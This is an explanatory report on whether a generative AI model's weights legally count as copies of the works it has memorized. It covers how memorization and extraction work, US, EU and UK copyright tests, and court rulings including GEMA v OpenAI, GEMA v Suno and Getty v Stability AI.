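# Whether a generative AI model is a copy of the works it has memorized

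## What the question is and the terms it turns on

A generative AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to produce text, images or other material in response to a request. Developers train the model by running it on a very large number of existing works and adjusting the weights until its outputs resemble those works. Most outputs match no particular work, but users can sometimes get a model to return a passage of a novel, the words of a song or a photograph almost exactly as it appeared in the training data. In those cases, the weights must encode something of the work. Copyright lawyers disagree about whether this makes the weights a copy of the work, in the sense that a DVD is a copy of a film.

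In most lawsuits over generative AI, authors, publishers and artists object to the copying a developer does to train a model, or to outputs that resemble their work. A court can rule on both without deciding whether the model itself is a copy of the works it has memorized. Courts and litigants paid this question little attention until November 2025, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), by Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies in some of the American suits, and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale. That month, a Munich court found that song lyrics were present in OpenAI's models, and the High Court in London reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper wrote in mid-2026 that US courts had yet to face the issue.

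If the weights contain a copy of a book, then making the model copies the book, and so does every later download of the model. A company that puts an openly released model such as Meta's Llama 3 on its own server would make another copy, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the book's text. If the weights hold only information from which a computer could assemble the book on request, the output may infringe copyright, but the model probably does not. A developer can filter out outputs that match known books, but this doesn't change the weights, so any copy in them would remain. A court that finds an infringing copy may order its destruction, which the *New York Times* requested for OpenAI's GPT models in its complaint of December 2023.

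A copy may be lawful because the work is in the public domain, the owner has licensed it, or a defence such as fair use (the US rule that excuses some unlicensed copying) applies. This report covers the earlier question of whether the model is a copy at all.

### How weights turn into text

*Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple model with one weight, which classifies a temperature as above or below average for New York. Training consists of averaging the city's past temperatures, and the average is the weight. Nobody could recover the reading for a given day from that one number. Current language models have billions of weights, so it isn't safe to assume that their training data can't be recovered.

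A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The dog barked at the", it might give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". During training, an algorithm compares these predictions with the token that came next in the training text, then changes the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable. Mathematically, the model is therefore trained to reproduce the training text, although the developer wants a model that copes with new text. The algorithm treats the passages that end up memorized the same way as the rest.

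The weights supply only probabilities. To produce text, a computer also needs a decoding rule for picking one token from the list. It then adds that token to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time, barring small differences in hardware and software. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same weights might follow "Harry" with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

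For a passage of *n* tokens, the probability that sampling produces exactly that passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the probability of the correct token, given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. Small differences in p compound quickly. The calculation below is for a passage of 50 tokens, which is a few dozen words.

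| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.6 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | about 0.005 | about 200 |
| 0.3 | about 7 in 10²⁷ | about 10²⁶ |

In the first row, sampling produces the passage more than half the time. In the second, a user who kept sampling would get it in an afternoon. In the third, sampling would in practice never produce it, though the odds are still far better than the 1 in 10²⁵⁰ for a model that picked each token at random from 100,000. The decoding rule can completely change these results. Suppose each correct token has a probability of only 0.3 but every rival has less. Greedy decoding then returns the passage every time, even though sampling from the same weights would in practice never produce it.

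Memorization here depends on the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations of a text. Lemley and Cooper describe the distribution as "sharply peaked" on the memorized text, and compare it to a loaded die that lands on three 95 times in 100. The probability can also be spread over several near-identical versions that differ by a comma or a spelling, in which case the figure for the exact passage understates how much the model retains. Unlike with an ordinary text file, nobody can generally open the file of weights and point to where the passage is stored.

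### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

"Memorization" sounds like something a person does on purpose, and in legal argument the word has caused trouble. The definition that lawyers now cite most comes from Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*. Grimmelmann is a law professor at Cornell, and Cooper is the same computer scientist who later wrote with Lemley. A model has memorized a piece of training data, on their definition, when four things hold:

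1. Someone can reconstruct the material from the model. Any method counts, including methods that nobody has yet invented.
2. The result is an exact or near-exact copy. They deliberately set no threshold, since closeness means different things for a photograph and a paragraph, and ask only that whoever applies a threshold apply it consistently.
3. The copy covers a substantial portion of the original.
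4. It reproduces that specific piece of training data, as opposed to something the model pieced together from many sources.

When prompted with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a slightly grainy version of one particular photograph of her from its training data, which is an example of memorization. Another image generator, DALL·E 3, produced pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, but no such picture existed for the model to memorize. The character is still recognizable and may well raise copyright problems of its own. An artist's general style falls outside the definition of memorization for the same reason as the Telford pictures.

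Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish three ways memorized material can be revealed. *Extraction* is when a user intentionally gets the model to output a near-exact copy of training data. *Regurgitation* is when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. *Reconstruction* is obtaining the copy from the model by any means, whether by prompting or by analyzing the weights directly. Every extraction is also a regurgitation, and either one is evidence of memorization, but a model may have memorized a text that no known prompt brings out.

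Their analogy for this last case is Google Books. Google has complete scans of the books but shows searchers only short snippets. It permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one page in every ten, though the withheld text is still in its database. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because Google can look up the contents of a database and a model does not store its contents in that form. The comparison still helps explain why the distinction matters in court. OpenAI responded to the *Times* by saying that the newspaper's prompts were misuse and not typical of real users. That objection is relevant to how often regurgitation happens and who is responsible for it. It has much less force against a claim about what the weights contain, and Cooper and Grimmelmann go on to argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it in the legal sense.

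### Three legal tests

The technical definition settles nothing by itself, because each legal system has its own test and the tests ask for different things.

In the United States, section 106 of the Copyright Act gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work "in copies", along with rights to prepare derivative works and to distribute copies to the public. Section 101 defines copies as "material objects" in which a work is fixed by any method, including one invented after Congress passed the Act, and from which the work can be perceived, reproduced or otherwise communicated, directly or with the aid of a machine. A work is fixed only if its embodiment is stable enough to last for more than a transitory time. Strictly speaking, then, the disk that holds a model's weights could be a copy, but the file of weights could not. It is harder to decide whether a work "can be" reproduced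 from an object that yields it only with some probability, after the right prompt and under the right decoding rule.

EU law has no equivalent of the material object. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, the EU's main copyright directive of 2001, requires member states to give authors control over reproduction, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent. The right covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", and the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Copyright and related rights in the information society*, repeats that wording. This breadth helps claimants because an unfamiliar format is no obstacle and reproducing part of a work is enough. A court must still decide whether a model's statistical weights reproduce a work or only make its reproduction possible.

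The United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats storing a work electronically as copying, which covers a model trained in the UK. If the developer trained the model elsewhere, as many do, a claimant must turn to the rules on secondary infringement, which forbid importing, selling or commercially possessing an "infringing copy". An infringing copy is an "article" whose making infringed copyright or, if the article is imported, would have infringed copyright if it had been made in the UK. This definition raises two questions that the American and EU tests do not. The first is whether something intangible, such as a downloadable file, can be an article. The second is whether an article can be an infringing copy because its making involved copying, even if the finished article contains no copy.

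### Where the question came from

Computer scientists studied memorization for years before copyright lawyers took an interest, mostly because a model that repeats its training data can leak private information. In July 2023, about forty researchers and lawyers, including employees of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, spent a day in round-table discussion at a workshop in Honolulu. Cooper and colleagues wrote the workshop's report. They took no position on whether a model is a copy and expressly left the details of copyright doctrine to other work.

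They did supply vocabulary, though they did not define it consistently. The main text treats memorization and regurgitation as roughly interchangeable, both meaning that a model encodes details of its training data and can therefore generate close matches. A footnote gives a stricter usage, in which regurgitation is the ability to output training data and memorization means that the model contains "a perfect copy", whether or not the model ever outputs it. The glossary counts an example as memorized if information about it is discoverable inside the model by any means. This is looser than the definition Cooper and Grimmelmann adopted the next year, since information about a text can be much less than the text itself. Whether "memorization" in this literature means "copy" therefore depends on which definition is being used.

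Cooper and colleagues were also wary of metaphors, including their own field's term, "memorization." People memorize deliberately, but a model has no intentions, so the word can only refer to a property of weights and outputs that researchers define. Cooper and colleagues thought it misleading to describe AI output as a collage, because the model does not go back to the training works and splice pieces together. A language model also differs from a search engine, because it has only its weights and does not look up entries in a database. These points count against picturing a folder of books inside the model, but they do not show that the weights lack the books' text. Cooper and colleagues say that weights can encode information about particular examples. A developer cannot simply delete a work on request, as a video site deletes a file, because each example's influence is dispersed through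 the weights. The dependable way to remove it is to train the model again.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), three of the workshop's organizers, gave the first detailed legal treatment in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, which the *Journal of the Copyright Society* published in 2025. They followed American copyright law through each stage of building and using a model. They thought a model easily met the fixation requirement, since developers store models for far longer than the few seconds that have troubled courts in other cases. The harder issue was substantial similarity, the American test of whether one work takes enough of another to infringe. The law treats a Blu-ray disc as a copy of a film even though nobody can read the disc unaided, and they reasoned that a model could likewise be a copy of a novel even though a reader would see only a list of numbers. They proposed that a model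 is a substantially similar copy of a work if it can generate that work as an output. On this theory, unless a defence applies, the model itself infringes directly even if nobody ever generates the work. They called the condition sufficient but not necessary because researchers might one day recover works from weights without prompting the model.

Lee and colleagues also considered whether a model is a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film adaptation. They wrote that a model is "more clearly a derivative work" than it is an exact reproduction, because it is based on its training data. Their main authority was *Micro Star v. FormGen*, a 1998 appeals court decision about fan-made levels for the video game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for where to place it, yet the court held that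 they infringed as unauthorized sequels. On a broad reading of the case, a model is a derivative work if it has an identifiable part that derives from a training work. A narrower reading would also require that the model be able to generate something substantially similar to the work. Lee and colleagues did not choose between the readings, and thought the exact border between reproduction and adaptation almost entirely academic because the remedies are the same. American judges have since been unreceptive to the broad reading, and Lemley and Cooper report that courts generally rejected claims that a model is a derivative work simply because of what its developer trained it on.

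The remaining condition, about capability, is incomplete because Lee and colleagues named no minimum probability. A model that samples from its full vocabulary can in principle produce any text, at odds like those in the last row of the table or far longer. Copyright law separately requires actual copying, which rules out works that were never in the training data. That requirement does not rule out a book that the model trained on but barely retained, and for such a book it is unclear how likely the output must be for the model to count as "capable of generating" it.

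## The case that a model contains copies of the works it memorized

The argument starts from a model's output. In its complaint against OpenAI, the *New York Times* described giving GPT-4 part of a *Times* article and getting back the text that came next. Cooper and Grimmelmann print one such output beside the original article, an investigation of the New York taxi trade. GPT-4 continued the article with only scattered changes. It shortened "signature yellow cabs" to "yellow cabs" and left out a sentence about the more than $855 million the city made from taxi medallions.

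If the model had no search tool, the hundreds of matching words in its continuation must have come from its weights. The prompt did not contain them, a model would essentially never produce that many by luck, and a model keeps nothing from its training except its weights. A chatbot with a search tool could have looked the article up instead.

Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that the text was in the model before anyone typed the prompt. They describe memorization as something that happens during training, and regurgitation as a symptom of it. Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, however unusual the newspaper's prompts were.

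### From encoding to copy

Calling the weights a copy requires a further, legal argument. Nobody can read a newspaper article directly from a file of weights, but under the American definition, an object can be a copy even if people need a machine to read the work in it.

Congress chose that wording to override *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that a perforated roll for a player piano was not a copy of the song because people could not read it as music. The Copyright Act of 1976 dropped the requirement that a person be able to read a copy. On this argument, a disk of weights that a computer can turn back into the taxi article is a copy for the same reason a piano roll now is.

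The argument covers only what a model has memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that much of what a model does involves generalizing from large amounts of data, and general knowledge of how English sentences or taxi investigations go is not a copy of any of them. A novel's owner therefore has to show that the model memorized the novel, not just that the novel was in the training set. A model might also be a copy of only one chapter.

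How much a model memorizes also depends partly on its developer, who chooses the training data and how to train the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a developer always has the option of retraining, though they accept that it may be too difficult in practice. They take no position on whether any of these copies infringes.

### The comparison with a video recorder

Defenders of AI companies often describe a model as a general-purpose tool, like a video recorder. This comparison matters in US law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people taped on its Betamax machines because the machines had substantial lawful uses. If a model is the same sort of tool, users are mostly responsible for any infringement.

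Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model is better at producing some outputs than others, and that these may include memorized texts. A video recorder is sold without any films inside and records whatever its owner chooses, whereas GPT-4 could produce the rest of the taxi article without the *Times* supplying it. A recorder sold with a recorded tape already in it would be a closer comparison. *Sony* also concerned a manufacturer's liability for its customers' copying. Nobody in that case argued that the recorder was itself a copy of a film, so a model's many lawful uses don't settle whether its weights are a copy.

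The economist Tyler Cowen made a more extreme version of the objection. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick from exactly the right point, convert the length into binary and translate that into English, you can find that day's lead article in the *Times*. He proposed suing the toothpick company, and called the choice of point "a prompt".

The joke breaks down once you count the information. Instructions precise enough to find the article in a toothpick would have to be about as long as the article, so the article is in the instructions and the toothpick adds nothing. Compare the 50-token passage from the table in the previous section. A model that knew English but had never seen the passage might give each correct token a probability of 0.3, and would need about 10²⁶ attempts to produce it. To get it right on the first try, a model needs extra information about that passage:

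50 × log₂(1 / 0.3) ≈ 87 bits

A prompt that merely names the article supplies almost none of this, so the weights must.

Eighty-seven bits is the size of only about eleven typed characters, and the model's general knowledge of English supplies the rest of the passage. File compression works in much the same way. A good compressor stores only what it can't predict, and a compressed novel is still a copy of the novel. The weights can therefore contain a copy of the passage even if, as a sceptic could fairly say, what they hold about it is closer to a set of corrections than to a stored text.

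### The US Copyright Office

The US Copyright Office came close to saying that a model contains copies of the works it memorized in the pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training*, the third part of its report on copyright and AI, released in May 2025. It reasoned that if a model outputs a near-exact copy of a training example that was not in the prompt, the expression must exist in some form in the weights. In its view, whether the weights engage the reproduction right or the right to prepare derivative works depends on whether the model has retained substantial protectable expression from the work. If it has, the Office saw a strong argument that copying the weights is prima facie infringement, meaning infringement unless a defence applies. Someone who copies the weights could therefore be liable even if they had no part in the training.

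Critics object that the Office cites no case holding this, and that fairly describes American law at the time. Lemley and Cooper wrote a year later that the statute and the case law were "largely unhelpful" on the point. The Office's reading doesn't bind a court, so it is only as persuasive as its reasoning, which is essentially the argument from outputs to weights set out above.

### GEMA v OpenAI

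The Regional Court of Munich I was the first court to accept the argument, on 11 November 2025 (case 42 O 14139/24). GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors, according to *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026), a summary by the intellectual property consultancy Aera. The songs included Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos". OpenAI's models returned large parts of the lyrics when given simple prompts asking for them.

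OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training data but reflect only what they learned from the data as a whole. It added that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics.

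Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers reproduction in any form, and German law requires some physical embodiment of the work. The court found that the model's parameters embodied the lyrics, even though the lyrics were spread across them as numbers, because a work need only be perceptible indirectly, with technical help. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the users' prompts were too simple for the users to count as having written the outputs.

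Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, describes memorization as a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" and asks whether it should count as reproduction. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, reads the judgment as making the mere possibility of reconstructing a work an infringement, even if the model holds no physical copy. The court itself said the lyrics were in the parameters and treated the outputs as proof. Wyczik's reading and the court's account give the same result for lyrics that the model outputs on request, but they could differ for a work that someone can recover only with great effort.

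OpenAI's main defence was the text and data mining exception. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. The directive defines such mining as analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble a training corpus. Those copies serve the analysis and don't by themselves compete with the author's sales or licences.

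The court found that keeping a song's lyrics in a finished model is no longer analysis of the song and interferes with the author's ability to exploit the work. It also refused to extend the mining exception by analogy, because the risk of memorization arises on the developer's side and the author would have gone unpaid. The wording of Article 4 supports this conclusion, since it lets people keep their copies only for as long as the mining requires, while a company may offer a finished model to the public for years.

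Wyczik objects that the ruling undermines the purpose of the exception, because if a large model inevitably memorizes something, a right to train that doesn't cover the finished model is of little use. How strong this objection is depends on how far developers can reduce memorization, and Cooper and Grimmelmann's point about training choices suggests that the amount isn't fixed. But a developer who reduces memorization without eliminating it would still be liable for what remains, at least on the Munich court's view.

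### GEMA v Suno

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber applied its reasoning to music (case 42 O 763/25). Suno, a company based in Delaware, runs a service that generates songs from short written descriptions. The six songs at issue were "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", according to the German music site laut.de (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using "Forever Young", among others, during development.

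The court prohibited four acts, which Conventus Law lists in its account of the judgment:

- reproducing the compositions for training in the United States
- reproducing them in Germany through memorization in the model
- communicating them to the public by offering the model
- reproducing and communicating them through the outputs

The prohibition on offering the model follows from the theory that the model contains the songs. If it does, giving the public access to the model can infringe copyright in the songs, whatever any particular user asks for. A German court that finds a copy in Germany can also judge that copying under German law, even when the training took place abroad.

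The evidence was less clear-cut than in the OpenAI case. The outputs came from identical prompts repeated between 4 and 176 times. If a single match took 176 runs, the chance per run was a little over half a percent, about the same as for the passage in the earlier table that takes 200 attempts. The court still found memorization. It also relaxed the standard of completeness by not requiring the model to reproduce a whole composition. This was in line with earlier EU law. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an eleven-word extract can be a reproduction in part if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

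The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that a German court used JPEG and MP3 files to explain how a model could contain a song without containing a recording of it. Both formats are lossy, meaning they discard detail. A JPEG stores numbers describing how brightness and colour vary across small blocks of a picture, and software uses them to build an approximation of the original. An MP3 of "Rasputin" is still a copy of the song, even though playing it doesn't reproduce the original sound exactly.

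The comparison to an MP3 file is a good answer to the objections that weights are only numbers and that the output isn't exact, but a weaker one to the objection that a model reproduces a work only with some probability. An MP3 player returns the same song every time, while Suno's model might return something else on most runs. An MP3 file also doesn't mix one song's data with that of countless others. To extend the comparison to a model, one has to assume that something can be a copy even if a machine recovers it only some of the time.

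Suno also relied, unsuccessfully, on its model's limited capacity. A model much smaller than its training data can't have kept all of it, but GEMA had to show only that the model kept enough of six songs. All six were hits, and a model is more likely to memorize a work that appears many times in its training data.

The court applied US law to the training and rejected the fair use defence after discussing it for some thirty pages. According to The Freelance, it found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions. But it declined to say whether weights are copies under US law, so its finding on memorization rests on German and EU law.

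According to the latest reports, neither judgment is final. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI's appeal was pending and Suno could still appeal to the Munich Court of Appeal. Both rulings also came from the same chamber of a first-instance court, so the second adds less independent support than a ruling from another court would. The High Court in London had rejected the same idea for Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

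### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case has now reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings on the meaning of EU law bind the German courts. *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) is an awkward case for settling the status of model weights. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, relies on the special right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and claims no copyright in the articles themselves. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case's main example, in which a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned.

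The dispute is mostly about retrieval. Gemini can fetch web pages while it prepares an answer, so an answer may closely follow an article that the model hasn't memorized. The inference in the *Times* example would have the same gap if the model had used a search tool.

The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court before it rules, proposed that it declare the training questions inadmissible because they are hypothetical. According to the Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had used Like Company's articles to train Gemini, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

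Szpunar (2026) takes the view in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. He considers "the trained model in itself" separately from training and the stages before it. He also warns that on hypothetical matters he sometimes gives only a provisional view, which he might refine in future cases, and this limits how much either side can rely on this part of the opinion.

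He was more definite about the text and data mining exception, saying that as a general rule it permits the use of protected works for training. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the conditions. A developer must have lawful access to the works, so it cannot use plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. It must also respect opt-outs, which have to be machine-readable for online material. A robots.txt file, the standard way for a website to give instructions to automated visitors, is enough.

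This general rule doesn't by itself contradict the Munich rulings. The Munich court also accepted that the exception can cover copying for a training corpus, but it disagreed with OpenAI about the lyrics that remained in the finished model. Suno would have trouble meeting Szpunar's conditions anyway because of how it obtained the songs.

Szpunar proposed that a chatbot's answer may infringe if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if the answer recognizably reuses so much of the article's expression that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in the article. Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe under this test.

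The opinion is not binding, though the Court often follows its Advocates General. The judges have begun deliberating. They had not ruled by 16 November, when Schrepel (2026) discussed the case in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. If they agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they can decide the case on Gemini's answers alone and leave open whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized.

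## The case that model weights are not copies

A week before the Munich ruling on song lyrics, the High Court in London dismissed Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. The two decisions conflict less than lawyers often suggest, because Getty never argued that the model contained its photographs.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty licenses photographs to newspapers, broadcasters and businesses. It accused Stability AI, the English company behind Stable Diffusion, of training the model on millions of them without permission. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim over training, because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the UK, and its claim over the model's outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The High Court of Justice's decision in *Getty Images (US)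 Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) therefore dealt mainly with trade marks, where Getty partly succeeded because some outputs carried its watermark, and with secondary infringement.

The secondary infringement rules cover an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights fit this description. Stability had copied Getty's photographs onto Amazon's cloud servers, and training on those copies had altered the weights, all of which Getty said would have infringed if done in the UK. Getty expressly did not claim that Stable Diffusion was a copy of its photographs or stored any of them, because its theory didn't require that.

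Stability replied that only a physical object can be an "article". Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. Under the 1988 Act, copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and she thought this broad enough to cover cloud storage, which did not exist when Parliament passed the Act. British courts generally read a statute in light of later technology. She also thought that limiting the word to physical objects would leave authors unprotected when somebody makes an electronic copy and deals in it electronically.

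Getty still lost, because Smith held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work at some point. Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which a judge treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Getty took this to mean that an article needn't retain the copy. Smith answered that the chip had at least held the data once, whereas Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph. At paragraph 600 she described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

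Getty warned that on this reading a developer could do its copying abroad and bring the resulting model into the UK. Smith answered that Parliament can't have meant the law to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. This doesn't really address the warning, because the parties disagreed about what an infringing copy is.

Smith had expert evidence about what the model stores, as well as Getty's concession. Professor Brox, one of the experts, compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with an early version of the model, which was 3.44 gigabytes. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller than the dataset, so they can't hold all the images. They could still hold some, which is also the weakness in Suno's argument in Munich about limited capacity. The experts in London agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it trained on.

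The photograph of Ann Graham Lotz is one such image. Getty offered no such evidence about its own works, and Smith noted that she had seen no evidence that the model had memorized any of them. In the Munich case, by contrast, memorization was the main factual dispute.

A claimant with good evidence of memorization could use parts of Smith's judgment. She accepted that an intangible file can be an article and that downloading a model to a computer in the UK counts as importing it. People there may have downloaded Stable Diffusion millions of times. Someone who uses the model through a website hosted abroad never receives the weights, so nobody imports them. An openly released model is therefore more exposed to such a claim than one kept on foreign servers.

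The claimant would also have to show that the developer knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy. Smith thought Stability knew enough to be liable if Getty's theory was right, because the company knew that the training data included images scraped without consent. She did not consider what a developer would have to know about memorization.

On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. In that ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ, and said that no court had previously considered it for an AI model. Getty argues that an infringing copy can exist without anyone having made an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade publication *Press Gazette*. Getty went to the Court of Appeal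 in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' analysis, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment appears to have followed yet.

If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK because of how its developer made it, even if it has memorized nothing. Owners of works the model barely retained could then sue over imports too. If Getty loses on the ground that an infringing copy must contain a copy, a later court will still have to decide whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it.

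### What extraction proves

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that models encode information about their training data, but deny that getting a text out of a model proves there was a copy inside. They see a PDF as a copy of a book because standard software can open it and reproduce the book exactly. If the PDF were encrypted and nobody had the key, it would hold just as much information about the book, but they think it would arguably no longer be a copy.

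Those who argue that model weights are not copies worry that some of what a model outputs during extraction comes from the person doing the extracting. They compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes effort and some idea of what you are looking for. Researchers extracted passages from *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book. In the London case, Getty got its watermark to appear by imitating the wording of its own captions.

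Haviv and colleagues illustrate this with brain scans. Neuroscientists can record a person's brain activity with an fMRI scanner while the person looks at a picture, then produce a recognizable version of the picture from the recording. This shows that the brain signals carried information about the picture, but not that the brain holds a copy. The reconstruction software has learned from many other images what pictures usually look like, and it fills in whatever the signal lacks.

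Lemley and Cooper reply that a language model generates the memorized text itself, whereas a scanner records only an indirect trace of the picture and needs separate software to turn that trace into an image. The decoding rule contains no information about *Gatsby*. A prompt can affect whether memorized text comes out, but a researcher can check that the prompt didn't supply it.

One such check uses books that the model can't have seen, such as sequels published after its training. If a good prompt and a general grasp of the author's style were enough, the model should sometimes produce passages from these books too. Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors put the probability of producing such a passage between 1 in 10²⁷ and 1 in 10¹⁶. A training passage that the model produces once in a thousand tries is at least ten trillion times more likely. The brain-scan analogy therefore fails for text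 that passes this check, but it is still a fair warning about experiments without one.

The encrypted PDF is harder to dismiss. It suggests that something containing the information in a work is a copy only if somebody can get the work out. But for some books anyone can do this. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released Meta model, produced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short snippet of its opening. Unlike a secret key, that snippet is available to anyone in a bookshop, so by the PDF standard this model looks like a copy of that book.

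Haviv and colleagues accept that some models contain copies, such as the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which classifies a new item by comparing it with stored examples, so its parameters are its training data. For other models, they want a formal test that works like an "oblivious PDF reader", which recovers a work without relying on prior knowledge of it. They have not produced one and say that doing so could be very challenging. Until someone does, their argument is better at casting doubt on particular experiments than at showing that weights contain no copies.

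They also rely on American cases about who is responsible for copying by an automated system. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let subscribers record programmes on its servers. The appeals court held that the subscribers made the recordings, because they chose what to record and pressed the button. Haviv and colleagues argue that a user who prompts a model plays a similar part. This may well matter for the output, but it matters less for the weights, which the developer made before any user typed a prompt. The *Cartoon Network* court was also deciding who had made the recordings, and did not doubt that they were copies.

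Lemley and Cooper mention a version of this argument that does apply to the weights. A court might say that the developer did not voluntarily copy a memorized text, because nobody chose to keep that particular text. The developer might then escape liability, but the text would still be in the weights.

Other critics object to the vocabulary. According to Lemley and Cooper, Aline Larroyed's *The Fallacy of the File* (2025) treats memorization as a metaphor and concludes that it is irrelevant to copyright, because a model does not store works the way a computer stores files. Lemley and Cooper also discuss Matthew Sag's *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (2026), which is more moderate. Sag accepts that some memorization matters to copyright, but he objects to describing a model as a compressed version of its training data, because most people hear "compression" and think of an MP3.

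Lemley and Cooper agree that a model isn't laid out like a folder of files and that training isn't like making a ZIP archive. But they reply that "memorization" and "compression" are also technical terms, which researchers can define and measure even if the everyday comparisons are poor. An unfamiliar format also can't settle whether a model is a copy, because American law defines "copy" broadly.

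But Sag has a point about compression. The link between prediction and compression holds for text on average, and Lemley and Cooper warn that it doesn't mean the model keeps a recoverable version of everything it trained on. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the image but add that some parts of the JPEG are much sharper than others. A novelist therefore can't show that a model kept a recoverable version of her book just by arguing that it compressed its training data.

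### Copies that nobody perceives

Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks that whether the weights contain a text is the wrong question. As Haviv and colleagues summarize his objection, the physical side of copying lies outside the expressive domain that copyright protects. A novel's copyright covers its expression, such as its wording and characters. On this view, if the weights encode the wording but nobody reads it there, nobody has used the novel's expression. Other scholars make the related argument that a purely technical reproduction communicates nothing and so does not use the work "as a work".

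This argument has some appeal as policy, since an author loses little from text that never leaves the weights. Lemley and Cooper are sympathetic but doubt that it describes current American law. Courts have protected unpublished letters, including J. D. Salinger's, so a work can have copyright without being communicated to the public. The Copyright Act uses the same definition of a copy for infringement as for protection. When calculating damages, an appeals court has also counted copies of software that nobody used.

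The Act's wording is also a problem for Bracha, because it counts an object as a copy if the work can be "reproduced" from it, whether or not anyone perceives the work. Lemley and Cooper would ideally like Congress to delete "reproduced", so that models would fall outside the definition and authors would sue over outputs instead. If Bracha were right about the existing law, that change would be unnecessary. The best judicial support for his side may be an appeals court's remark in *UMG v. Shelter Capital* (2013) that merely storing material no one could access is unlikely to infringe. That remark would support his position on text that nobody can extract, but not on the *Harry Potter* example.

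Wyczik, the critic of the Munich ruling, would say a model contains a copy of a work only if people can perceive the work through normal use. This objection is narrower than Bracha's. The test would exclude a text that only a researcher with elaborate prompts could extract, but it might well include the lyrics in the OpenAI case, which the model produced when users simply asked for them.

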